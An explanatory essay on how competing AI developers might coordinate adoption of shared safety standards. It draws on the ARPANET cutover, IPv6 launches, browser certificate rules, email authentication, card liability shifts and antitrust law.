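# Coordinating industry-wide adoption of AI safety protocols

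## What is a synchronised transition, and which AI safety measures need one?

Coordinating the adoption of AI safety protocols means getting many companies, most of them competitors, to adopt the same safety rules or formats at about the same time. Coordination is needed because some safety measures do little until most of an industry uses them. One example is a record that travels with an image and shows where it came from. If only half of the companies that make image generators attach this record, a viewer who sees an image without one cannot tell whether a camera or a model made it. Banks, telephone companies and internet operators have all had to make changes like this, some smoothly and some very slowly, and their experience is a guide to how AI companies might do it.

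A protocol is an agreed set of rules or formats that lets separate organisations' systems or reports work together. For example, two companies can exchange email because their servers follow the same rules, whoever made them. A synchronised transition is a change that many independent organisations make within the same planned period, either to replace an old protocol or to adopt one where none existed.

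Organisations can schedule such a change in two basic ways. On a flag day, everyone switches on one fixed date and the old method stops working, as when a country moves its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. In a coexistence period, the old and new methods both work for a planned time, and each organisation moves when it is ready. Either way, somebody usually has to organise the move. A convenor is a body that gets competitors to plan and move together, with or without legal power. A gatekeeper is a firm or operator that can refuse service to anyone who has not adopted the new method. A laggard is a participant that has not adopted the new method by the deadline. The term implies no blame, since laggards are often waiting for a supplier.

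### The ARPANET cutover of 1983

The best-known flag day in computing is 1 January 1983, when the ARPANET, the research network that the internet grew out of, changed its basic protocol. The US Department of Defense had funded the ARPANET since 1969. Its computers, or hosts, exchanged data through a layer of switches, under rules called the Network Control Program (NCP). NCP was inadequate for the radio and satellite networks that the department also funded, so in 1973 engineers began work on a replacement that could connect all of them. The result was the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol (TCP/IP), which still carry the internet's traffic. A host that had only NCP could not communicate directly with one that had only TCP/IP.

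The sites had long notice. Haughney (1980), in *ARPANET Newsletter*, wrote to the volunteer contact at each site on behalf of the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network. He told them that new protocols would replace NCP over the next three years and that they might want to start budgeting for the software. Sixteen months later, *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) gave the detailed schedule, with a complete switch on 1 January 1983. Each organisation had to begin converting its own hosts by January 1982. Most hosts were to have TCP/IP by July, and the last was to finish in November. A few relay hosts running both protocols would pass mail, files and remote logins between NCP and TCP/IP hosts until the final date, when the relays would close.

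Postel also estimated the load on the relays. Only an NCP-only host and a TCP-only host need a relay to communicate, so he multiplied the number of one by the number of the other. He expected 178 NCP-only hosts and 2 TCP-only hosts in January 1982, for a load of 356. The load would peak at 3,825 in September, with 85 NCP-only and 45 TCP-only hosts, and fall to zero by 31 December, when no NCP-only hosts would remain. If the first 200 hosts had split evenly into two incompatible halves, the load would have been 100 times 100, or 10,000. The expected peak was lower because hosts that run both protocols need no relay. Postel called the estimate "rather speculative", but it shows why demand on relays is highest in the middle of an overlap.

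Not everyone believed that the agency could enforce the date. Postel, in posts reproduced in Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol*, mentioned a claim that there was no technical way to force NCP out, and replied that a quite simple change to the switches' program would do it. The agency made that change temporarily in the autumn of 1982. The newsletters that Haughney had started scheduled it for four hours on 1 October, then 24 hours each on 15 November, 13 December and 14 December. During those periods the switches rejected every NCP message and returned a code meaning that communication was "administratively prohibited". Cerf (1993), in *How the Internet Came to Be*, explained that the agency wanted to convince people it was serious, and he is a good source on the motive because he had helped to run the programme. He remembered the first shut-off as happening in the middle of the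 year, but the newsletters are better evidence on dates because they were written at the time.

The trials also exposed how much was not ready. CMU CS general bboard's *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982) contains staff notices from Carnegie Mellon University, one of which warned that three of the university's machines would lose ARPANET service on 1 October. On 23 December the university had reasonably stable contact over TCP/IP with only a handful of other sites, and it expected degraded service for several months. Some of this was beyond its control, because the manufacturer of one of its systems had not released the necessary software until 15 December, seventeen days before the deadline.

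The agency went ahead anyway but allowed exceptions. A site that wanted to keep NCP had to apply with a justification, a conversion schedule, the source of its new software if known, and a list of the hosts it needed to reach. On 13 January 1983 the newsletter reported that the transition had taken place as scheduled, and listed 44 entries for which NCP still worked. Two were testing ports, and one belonged to the University of Delaware, which was relaying mail between the two protocols. Another belonged to the Network Information Center, which had warned sites without TCP/IP the previous September that the deadline was near. It already ran TCP/IP but had kept NCP open as well. All but one of the 44 entries had an end date, between 16 January and 1 May.

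Outside measurements are rougher. Smallberg (1983), in *Who Talks TCP?*, tried to log in over TCP to every address in the official host table at the start of February. Of 328 addresses, 183 accepted the connection and 65 were dead. Three weeks later, 190 of 325 accepted. These are not conversion rates, because the table included networks other than the ARPANET and a dead machine may have been off. They do show that TCP/IP was in wide use within weeks and that many listed machines were not answering. Malis (2020), in a mailing-list exchange titled *Question*, recalled writing the switch code that dropped NCP packets. In the same exchange, Alex McKenzie, another network veteran, put the end of the conversion at June 1983. A 1985 National Research Council report, summarised in BTW Media's *the flag day that changed authority governance after tcp ip cutover*, found that normal service returned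 within a few months but that some NCP use continued, possibly a little past June.

The ARPANET's transition from NCP had a coexistence period that ended in a flag day, when the switches began to refuse NCP by default. A few hosts had still not converted by then. Matthias Bärwolff, who raised the question with Cerf in 2009, argued that it was not a flag day, because the transition had taken more than a year and the deadline, "of course, was not met". He was right about the hosts, but the change to the switches took effect on schedule.

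This worked in large part because the network was small. Cerf remembered only a couple of hundred computers on it, few enough for the agency to keep a named contact at each site, consider each request for an exception separately and print the results on one page. The agency was also a gatekeeper, since it controlled the switches that all ARPANET traffic crossed. Cerf (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, told Bärwolff that for almost five years before the cutover he had been pushing to get TCP/IP built for as many operating systems as possible. He began to press for a mandatory transition only when those versions existed, in late 1981 or early 1982. Without that work, no site could have complied when the trial shut-offs came.

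### Flag day or coexistence

*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) covers the general form of this choice. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical design, issued the paper as RFC 8170, along with a checklist for transition plans. Planners must choose between a flag day and a period of coexistence only when the new method does not work with the old. If the two are compatible, different parties can switch at different times.

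Thaler considers a flag day impractical or even impossible with a large number of participants. The ARPANET had 44 exceptions on a network of about 250 hosts, or roughly one in six. By January 1993, Cerf counted more than 1.3 million computers on the internet, and the same proportion would have produced over 200,000 applications to read. By then there was also no single operator who could turn off the old protocol at its switches.

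Coexistence avoids a sudden switchover, but everyone has to maintain two systems for as long as the overlap lasts. The old method can also keep spreading during that time, so a longer overlap leaves more to remove at the end. The standard cautionary example is the move from version 4 to version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4 and IPv6). Engineers published IPv6 in 1995 because IPv4 was running short of addresses. The first transition plan, within a year, recommended coexistence in the expectation that IPv4 would fall out of use on its own. Instead, operators found ways to stretch the old addresses, and each workaround weakened the case for moving. Thaler reported that the transition was still in progress twenty-one years later. Some network operators blame the planning more than coexistence itself. In June 2026, a contributor to their mailing list who signs as John complained that the designers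 had ruled out a flag day, as their requirements said, and then left the transition to operators as an afterthought.

Running two protocols at once also weakens security, which matters most for safety measures, because an attacker will choose the weaker protocol. Making the stronger one the default may not be enough. An attacker can claim during negotiation not to support it, and a system that still accepts the old protocol for late adopters will fall back to it. As long as anyone can request the old protocol, the new one protects mainly against people who are not trying to get around it.

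Coexistence is still a good end state for some protocols. The designers of HTTP/2, a newer version of the rules for fetching web pages, never meant to abolish its predecessor. Where the old method does need to be removed, the overlap needs a stated way to end. This can be a date, such as 12 June 2009 for analogue television in the United States, or a threshold, with the old method removed once its use falls below some level. Thaler finds thresholds more useful than timelines in most internet transitions, because nobody can impose a timeline on them.

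### Three shared measures for AI

In AI, there is usually no old method to switch off. Media carries no record of its origin, software agents do not identify their owners, and companies describe failures in their own words or keep them private. Ending these practices would mean that someone starts refusing media, agents and reports that lack the new information. Three measures raise this problem.

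Content provenance is a machine-readable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. When only some firms adopt it, a missing record doesn't indicate forgery, because plenty of genuine media has no record either. A forger can use a generator that adds no record, in effect choosing the weaker of two protocols. Services that later handle the media must also preserve the record, since any one of them can undo the work of earlier services by discarding it.

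Agent identity is a verifiable statement of which AI agent is acting, who runs it and on whose authority it acts. An agent is a program that takes actions for someone, such as placing an order on a website. If only a few operators identify their agents, websites cannot turn away anonymous agents without losing legitimate customers, so a malicious operator can stay anonymous without penalty. Early adopters may even do worse than other operators, because websites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself.

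An incident reporting format is a common set of fields and definitions for reporting harm or near-harm involving AI. If only some companies adopt it, nobody can add up or compare the reports. The same fault in two companies' products may look like two unrelated accidents, and the most candid company appears to have the most accidents.

Much safety work does not depend on others in this way. A company that tests its own model before release can find and fix a dangerous behaviour even if no competitor tests anything. Thaler draws the same distinction for internet protocols, noting that adoption is easiest when a change benefits the organisation that makes it even if no one else follows, and that organisations have an incentive to delay when the benefits arrive only after many others have moved. Internal testing may still suffer when a company is rushing to release ahead of its rivals, but that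 is a problem of cost and competition, which a common date for switching formats would not solve.

Many measures combine both kinds. A company learns from a private log of its own incidents whether or not it shares them, but a common reporting format adds value only when others use it too. Similarly, test results help the company that ran the tests straight away, but a customer or regulator can compare them across companies only if the companies measured the same things in the same way. Only these shared standards, often a small part of the measure, need a synchronised transition, and a company can start on the rest without waiting for anyone.

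## Why do firms wait for one another, and what gets them to move?

A company can agree that a shared standard would be good for everyone, itself included, and still not adopt it. It may be willing to adopt the standard but unsure that its competitors will. Or it may expect to get most of the benefit from their adoption without paying for its own. These two problems look alike from outside, because either way no company adopts the standard, but they need different remedies. A small example with invented numbers shows the difference.

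### The waiting game

Suppose ten firms are each deciding whether to adopt a new protocol. Adoption costs a firm 6 and brings it 1 for every other firm that adopts. If all ten adopt, each gains 9 and pays 6, so each is 3 better off. A firm that adopts alone loses 6, and a firm that stays out neither pays nor gains anything.

Universal adoption and no adoption are both stable, because a firm does better by adopting the new protocol when the other nine have and by keeping the old one when none have. A firm breaks even when six others adopt, so it will switch only if it expects more than six of its nine competitors to switch too. Ten firms that would all prefer the new protocol can therefore stay with the old one because each is unsure that enough others will switch.

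A trusted common date can be enough to end the waiting. It changes what each firm expects the others to do, even though it doesn't change the benefits or costs of adopting. A firm that expects the other nine to adopt on 1 June does best by adopting then too, so nobody has to force it. If firms expect the date to slip, they will keep waiting.

The economists Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when a better alternative exists. They found that this cannot happen if the firms have identical preferences and complete information, but it can if their information is incomplete. They called this failure to switch "excess inertia".

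The firms in the ten-firm example can get stuck, even though they are identical and know all the numbers, because they choose all at once. In Farrell and Saloner's model, firms decide over a series of periods. Suppose the ten firms decide in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones did. If nine have adopted, the tenth will too, because it gains 3. The ninth firm knows this, so it will adopt if eight have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first can safely adopt, knowing that the rest will follow.

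That chain depends on every firm being sure about all the others. If three of the ten would never adopt, the other seven would only break even, and with four holdouts the other six would lose money. The first firm will hold back even if it only suspects this. Farrell and Saloner also discussed how far communication can solve the problem, and one way to communicate is to publish a date with a list of committed firms.

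Even a firm that trusts the others may not want to move early. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when a transition has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. The paper also described the opposite error, "excess momentum", in which an industry moves too readily and strands users of the old standard. A convenor could contribute to this error by moving a whole industry to the wrong standard.

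Some economists doubt that such traps are common. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that there is little evidence of markets failing in this way, because property rights, private deals or governments can usually correct the problem. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) counters with a study showing that larger banks adopted cash machines sooner than smaller ones. That fits the theory, since a bank with many branches gets much of the benefit of a network from its own machines. But the study does not settle the argument, because large banks may have moved sooner simply because they had more money to spend.

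### When it pays to stay out

Now suppose the other numbers stay the same, but a firm that stays out still gains 0.8 for every firm that adopts. For example, a company that publishes no reports of its own AI incidents can learn from its competitors' reports. If the other nine firms adopt, the tenth gets 3 by joining them and 7.2 by staying out.

| Other firms that adopt | Result of adopting | Result of staying out | Penalty that would make adopting better |
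|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | above 6 |
| 3 | −3 | 2.4 | above 5.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.8 | above 4.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 7.2 | above 4.2 |

Each firm now does better by staying out, however many others adopt. If every firm follows its own interest, all ten get nothing, although each could have had 3 if all had adopted. This is a free-riding game, and setting an adoption date does not solve it. A credible date works in the waiting game because it removes the doubt about other firms that holds each firm back. In the free-riding game, the more confident a firm is that the other nine will adopt on 1 June, the more confident it can be of getting 7.2 by staying out.

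Universal adoption would not last either, even if a convenor achieved it. Once one firm has left, each of the remaining nine earns 2 and could earn 6.4 by leaving as well. The gain from leaving rises from 4.2 to 4.4 and keeps rising with each departure.

Once all ten firms have adopted the protocols, a penalty above 4.2 would keep them from dropping out. If none has adopted and they don't coordinate, the penalty must be above 6, because the first firm to adopt loses 6 and has no fellow adopters to offset the loss. Ozment and Schechter make the same point about legal mandates. If avoiding the penalty is the first adopter's only benefit, the penalty has to exceed the whole cost of adopting.

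A date still helps once there is some penalty for not adopting. With a penalty of 5, a firm that expects nobody else to adopt will pay it and stay out, while a firm that expects everybody else to adopt will join them. This is the waiting game again, and a trusted date can move firms to the better outcome, in which they all adopt. The date in effect lowers the necessary penalty from 6 to 4.2. The penalty might come from a regulator, a gatekeeper or the threat of legal liability. A subsidy could replace it but would have to be just as large, cutting the cost of adoption from 6 to below 1.8.

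### When one party pays and another gains

Real firms differ, and the firm that has to make a change is often not the one that benefits. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, reviewed several internet protocols for the Internet Architecture Board and concluded that a protocol succeeds most easily when the organisations that have to deploy it are the ones that gain most from it.

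One example is multicast, which lets a sender transmit a single copy of a video stream that the network then duplicates for each viewer. The sender saves bandwidth, but the network operator has to do the copying and, if it charges by bandwidth used, also loses revenue. Agreeing on a common adoption date would not make multicast attractive to the operator. Address sharing, which lets a whole household use one internet address, spread without coordination because each person who installed it benefited immediately.

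If the benefit can't be moved to the party that has to act, it may be possible to reduce the burden of acting to almost nothing. Thaler gives the example of Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets network equipment warn of congestion before it has to discard data. It works only if the sender, the receiver and the equipment between them all support it. Early attempts crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to block the signals. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to use the feature when a client requested it, but not to request it themselves, which carried almost no risk for the server. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 11 per cent in 2011 and 65 per cent in late 2014, with no deadline, because it came with the operating system. Clients and network equipment still had to adopt it before anyone benefited much.

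### How many firms have to move first

Ozment and Schechter modeled how a security protocol gets its first users. In their model, users can see who has already adopted the protocol and can wait until the benefit of joining exceeds the cost. Adoption therefore needs an order in which each new user gains by joining the existing ones. Often no such order exists, because the cost to the first few users would exceed the benefit. Once the number of users passes a tipping point, adoption continues without further help.

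The tipping point depends on how the benefit grows as more firms adopt. In the ten-firm example, each additional adopter adds the same benefit. Ozment and Schechter preferred a model in which early adopters add the most, with a benefit of ln(1 + *Qx*), where *x* is the fraction of users who have adopted and *Q* is set so that the benefit reaches its maximum when everyone has. In a large population with a cost of 6 and a maximum benefit of 9, the tipping point is at two-thirds of users if the benefit grows in a straight line, but at about 5 per cent with their formula. An organiser who knows which model is closer to the truth can decide whether to recruit a few large firms or most of the industry.

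Protocols that prove who sent a message have an additional drawback. As with content provenance, a missing signature proves nothing while adoption is partial, so a recipient must either accept unsigned mail and give up the protection, or reject it and lose touch with everyone who has not adopted the protocol. Ozment and Schechter propose a reliable way to check who has adopted, so that recipients can reject unsigned mail sent in an adopter's name and still accept it from everyone else. A public register of companies that mark all their AI output could do something similar for content provenance, as long as other services did not strip the marks.

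They list six ways to reach the tipping point:

- require everyone to adopt;
- require only some users to adopt, enough to start the rest;
- bundle the protocol with something that early adopters want;
- design it to be useful inside a single organisation;
- get a group to adopt together;
- subsidise the cost.

Firms can adopt a safety protocol as a group, on a common date, but somebody has to recruit the members, draft an agreement and perhaps enforce it.

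Case studies of earlier technologies show how differently adoption can turn out. SSH, a secure way to control a remote computer, spread easily because an organisation got nearly the full benefit by switching its own machines. Companies had bought their first fax machines for a similar reason, to connect their own offices. Organisations also used IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic, in private networks for their staff, but this did nothing to encourage its use between organisations. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to adopt HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol. Merchants complied, but there were too few of them to get other sites to follow. In 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 of the necessary certificates, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone.

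Ozment and Schechter also forecast that subsidies, partial mandates and bundling would together bring about widespread adoption of DNSSEC, which protects the internet's directory of names against forgery, though they declined to say how fast. Eighteen years later, APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, published *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), which opens by describing technologies that stay partially adopted for so long that the original case for them is out of date. The model is useful for explaining why adoption stalls, but it has a poor record of predicting when a stall will end.

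### World IPv6 Day and World IPv6 Launch

IPv6, the long-delayed replacement for IPv4, is a better test of whether setting a date gets firms to move. By 2011, large websites were reluctant to go first because some users had faulty IPv6 connections, and a site that turned on IPv6 might stop working properly for them. Those users might then leave for competitors that had stayed on IPv4. Much of the risk of moving therefore came from moving alone, and would disappear if competitors moved at the same time.

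The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open internet standards, got competing companies to turn on IPv6 together for a single day, World IPv6 Day, in June 2011. The organisers announced beforehand what they would measure and that participants could switch back at the end. The common date meant that nobody would lose customers to a more cautious competitor, and the time limit meant that any damage would be brief. Some participants found no problems and left IPv6 on. Others turned it off, and the number of sites offering it rose sharply on the day and then fell, according to measurements that Mat Ford of the Internet Society presented in *World IPv6 Launch* (McGann, 2012).

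The second event, on 6 June 2012, was meant to be permanent. Leading websites, internet providers and makers of home routers turned on IPv6 by default. Large providers aimed to connect at least 1 per cent of their users. To reach even that share, Time Warner Cable had to enable half of its cable modems, because only about half of its customers' operating systems supported IPv6 and few customers connected a computer directly to the modem. Comcast had to cover about half of its network to reach 2 per cent.

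This time many more sites took part, and the number stayed up afterwards. Google handled 75 per cent more searches over IPv6 on the day. Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, served more than three billion IPv6 requests in 24 hours and saw over 400 times as many IPv6 addresses as in 2011. Lorenzo Colitti, who led Google's work on IPv6, said that IPv6 traffic was growing 2.5 times a year relative to IPv4. He jokingly extrapolated this to half of all traffic in about six years, or roughly 2018.

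It took much longer. *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone* (Ford, 2022) reported that the share of Google's users who connected over IPv6 grew from 35 to 40 per cent in the year to April 2022. The next ten points took almost four years, and the share first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 per cent (Ford, 2026). Colitti was talking about traffic and this figure counts users, so the comparison is loose, but IPv6 is further behind on other measures. The network engineer Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube, and that IPv6 was about 10 per cent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) also warns that a single global figure hides very uneven adoption.

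It is fair to credit the events with ending the websites' reluctance to go first. Thaler attributes the Launch's success largely to the Internet Society's role in getting competitors to move together, and adds that the events gave equipment makers a target date and a list of features to support. More sites joined in 2012 than in 2011, and they stayed, which supports this view. The evidence is limited, however, because the Internet Society organised both the Launch and the panel where these results appeared, and there was no comparison group of sites or providers. Some of the growth also had other causes. Phones on Verizon Wireless's new mobile network accounted for over a third of Akamai's IPv6 traffic on the day, and the company would presumably have built that network anyway.

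The events deserve much less credit for the 50 per cent. Thaler finds that deployment rose significantly only a few years after various regions had run out of IPv4 addresses. Until then most providers had little reason to move, even with a set date, because websites that added IPv6 kept IPv4 as well, and a provider that did nothing could still connect its customers to all of them. Japan and South Korea offered tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, but Thaler judges that few of these measures were worth enough to drive much deployment. Organisations that kept growing after the addresses ran out had the strongest incentive. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that over half of measured website hosts now offer IPv6, but that this depends heavily on a few big platforms.

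### Which game are AI developers playing?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this kind of reasoning to the companies that build the most capable models. The paper is about preparing for emergencies that prevention fails to stop and that several companies have to respond to. Mengesha describes this preparation as a public good because everyone benefits from it, while the costs fall on the companies that slow down, restrict their products or keep emergency capacity in reserve. The paper predicts free-riding and holdouts, so the problem it describes is the free-riding game.

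But Mengesha also thinks that some of the inaction comes from waiting. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups had to invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they were uncertain where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha attributes this to uncertainty about what others will do, which makes each person less willing to contribute. This is plausible, but free-riding could produce the same result, since someone who doesn't know where the danger point is may also doubt that their own contribution matters.

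Mengesha's proposed remedy addresses both waiting and free-riding. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do in a given emergency and what would trigger that response. Mengesha argues that this transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially without legal commitments, which would be true if the main problem is that firms are waiting for one another. The proposal also includes penalties and rewards of the kind needed to deter free-riding. Companies would post financial bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act on their own triggers, and those with better plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. Mengesha accepts that the registry might not fully solve the problem without strong institutions to verify and enforce commitments, but expects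 even partial coordination to be better than none.

Some developers already make their safeguards depend on what others do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's framework allows it to lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same capability threshold without one, and regards this as relaxing Anthropic's commitments. In principle, such a clause could also discourage free-riding. If nine firms in the example promised to abandon the protocol as soon as the tenth stayed out, the tenth would get 0 instead of 7.2 and would do better to join and get 3. But if the nine carried out the threat, each would lose the 2 it was still earning, so the tenth might not believe them. With safety protocols, they would also be removing protections from the public to punish a competitor.

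*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) covers standards of evidence for safety research, such as having an independent team check a result. In a pilot sample of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited such a check of its main claim. Navaie treats adoption by a single party as a coordination problem in which the first mover is at a disadvantage, and looks to institutions to overcome it. This is more consistent with firms waiting for one another, but it is only indirect evidence about the industry because it concerns how researchers support their claims more than what developers build into their products.

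Neither paper estimates what a shared measure would cost a developer or how much a holdout would gain from everyone else's adoption. The holdout's gain determines whether firms are free-riding or waiting for one another, and it probably differs between measures. Incident reporting looks closer to free-riding, because a company can use its competitors' reports without filing any. Agent identity may be closer to waiting, because once most operators identify their agents, websites can turn away the anonymous ones with little loss.

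## Who can make a whole industry move?

To get firms to adopt a shared standard when they gain by staying out, someone has to set a deadline and penalize the firms that miss it. Browser makers, email providers, card networks and the European Union have each imposed such a penalty on an industry, with very different delays and side effects.

### Browsers and website certificates

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, which it gets from a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder used a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, to issue false certificates for Google and other sites, whose owners had no easy way to find out. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities submit each new certificate to public logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each log returns a signed receipt, which reaches the browser along with the certificate.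 Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

The specification appeared in 2013. In 2016 Google announced that Chrome would require receipts for all new certificates from October 2017, a deadline it later postponed. Chrome blocked a site with a full-page warning if its certificate was issued after 30 April 2018 without receipts. Apple set a similar rule for certificates issued after 15 October that year. In a study published in 2018, Quirin Scheitle and colleagues found support for the system on 33 per cent of the connections they observed. By mid-2021 the last exempt certificates had expired, so every public site had to comply to open normally in Chrome.

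The change caused little disruption because it applied only to new certificates, and because relatively few authorities did the work for millions of sites. An authority could hardly refuse, since few customers would buy a certificate that Chrome rejects.

The browser makers used the same power to shorten the life of certificates. A shorter life limits the damage from a stolen or mistaken certificate, but sites must renew more often. In 2019 Google proposed a limit of about one year at the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers vote on common rules. The browser makers supported the proposal, but it failed because the authorities voted against it, 20 to 11. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would enforce a 398-day limit anyway, for certificates issued from September 2020, and the other large browsers followed.

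In April 2025 the Forum voted on a much stricter proposal from Apple. No authority opposed it, probably because the authorities had learned in 2020 that voting no would not stop the browsers. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. The steps give site operators time to automate renewal, since renewing by hand every few weeks is impractical.

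### Bulk email

Google and Yahoo run the mailboxes that many companies need to reach. In October 2023 both announced rules for bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Bulk senders had to authenticate their mail with two existing methods, one that lists the servers allowed to send for a domain and one that adds a digital signature. They also had to publish a DMARC record, which tells receiving mail servers what to do with mail that fails the checks.

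Ozment and Schechter had warned about the loss of legitimate mail. Google and Yahoo limited that loss by applying the full rules only to large senders, who had the resources to comply and the most to lose. Google phased in the penalty, returning temporary errors for some noncompliant mail from February 2024 and rejecting a share of it from April. Senders had until June to add a one-click way to unsubscribe.

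Google reported that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion. EasyDMARC, which sells email authentication services, found DMARC records on 27 per cent of 1.8 million leading domains in 2023 and 48 per cent in 2025. But senders can comply with the rules by publishing a record that requests no action against forged mail. Many domains have published only that, which satisfies the carriers' checks but does not fully protect against forgery.

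### The cost of card fraud

When someone copied the magnetic stripe of a US payment card and used the copy in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover changed this on 1 October 2015, without requiring shops to buy new terminals. From then on, if the original card had a chip and the shop could read only the stripe, the loss fell on the shop's side. If both the card and the shop had chip technology, or neither did, the issuing bank still paid.

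Visa counted 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015, less than a tenth of the total. By 2019 there were 3.7 million, or about 80 per cent. Counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip terminals had fallen by 87 per cent, but criminals also moved to online purchases, where the chip gave no protection. Progress was slower than with certificates because the penalty varied between merchants. An electronics shop could expect large losses from copied cards, while a café might reasonably decide that a new terminal cost more than the fraud. Fuel stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace, had a later deadline, which the networks postponed twice.

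Liability works well for card payments because the networks process every payment and know which terminal accepted a false card. Responsibility for harm from AI is harder to assign. A court might have to decide whether a missing provenance record caused someone to believe a fake video, or which company's agent placed a fraudulent order. Ordinary liability could even discourage operators from identifying their agents, since doing so makes them easier to sue. A rule modelled on the card shift would put the loss on whichever party had failed to use the common method.

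### What a law adds

The EU's common charger shows what a law can add to a voluntary agreement. In 2009 the European Commission persuaded the main phone makers, including Apple, to sign a voluntary agreement on a common charger. The number of charger types fell from about 30 to three, but Apple kept its own connector and complied by offering an adapter. In 2018 about 21 per cent of the chargers sold with phones in the EU still used Apple's connector. The Commission proposed a law in September 2021, the EU adopted it in November 2022, and it applied to new phones from 28 December 2024. Apple switched the iPhone to the required connector in September 2023, over a year before the deadline.

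The law applied even to a large company that profited from staying out and that no gatekeeper could refuse. It also binds firms that enter the market later, and companies can comply without reaching any agreement with their rivals. But the requirement took effect fifteen years after the voluntary agreement and more than three years after the formal proposal, and AI products change far more in three years than phone connectors do. A law can still help before it applies if firms believe the deadline will hold and start early, as Apple did.

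### What competition law allows

When rivals agree on a standard and a date for adopting it, their agreement is subject to competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn price-fixing among rivals without considering justifications. They usually judge a joint technical standard under the rule of reason, which weighs its effects, and they look closely at how the group reached it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the association's role did not shield the manufacturers from antitrust liability.

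Setting a common date can lead to a lawsuit. In 2016 merchants sued the four card networks, alleging that they had conspired to shift fraud costs onto merchants in the same way on the same day, so that no merchant could seek better terms from another network. Visa and Mastercard later agreed to pay about $200 million to settle. A shared format for incident reports would not shift costs in this way, but a convenor should still record why a common date is necessary and let affected firms help choose it.

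AI companies have less official guidance on working together than they once had. Just Security describes in-house lawyers' caution as a main reason that laboratories do not collaborate more on security, and notes that US antitrust agencies added to that caution in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Evan Miller, a lawyer in private practice, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, however, that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests.

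Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a group whether it intends to challenge a plan. They were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is much riskier legally than agreeing how to label an image. One contributor cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) as a possible bar to trading off competition against safety. In that case the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for a ban on competitive bidding.

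EU law draws a similar line under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission's 2023 guidelines normally clear a standard if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, firms can get access on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A voluntary target date for a synchronised transition meets the last condition. A binding promise to adopt by that date doesn't, so it falls outside the safe harbour and the parties would have to assess its effects on competition.

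It is also illegal for companies to agree to do no more than the minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission accepted that much of the carmakers' technical cooperation was legitimate. By the same reasoning, AI developers could agree on a minimum set of fields for an incident report, but they could not agree to publish only those fields.

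In both jurisdictions, it is safer for firms to agree openly on the standard and then decide individually whether to refuse service to those that don't adopt it. Apple's 2020 decision on certificates was an example. A joint refusal looks like a boycott, although a dominant firm can also break the law by acting alone.

### The year 2000 exemption and a proposal for AI

Congress once granted a temporary antitrust exemption so that companies could work together to meet an industry-wide technical deadline. Many older computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies needed to tell one another which products would fail and to coordinate repairs, but their lawyers worried about contact between competitors. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 exempted agreements made solely to correct or avoid such failures, or to share information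 about them. The exemption did not cover boycotts or agreements to divide markets or fix prices or output. It ended on 14 July 2001.

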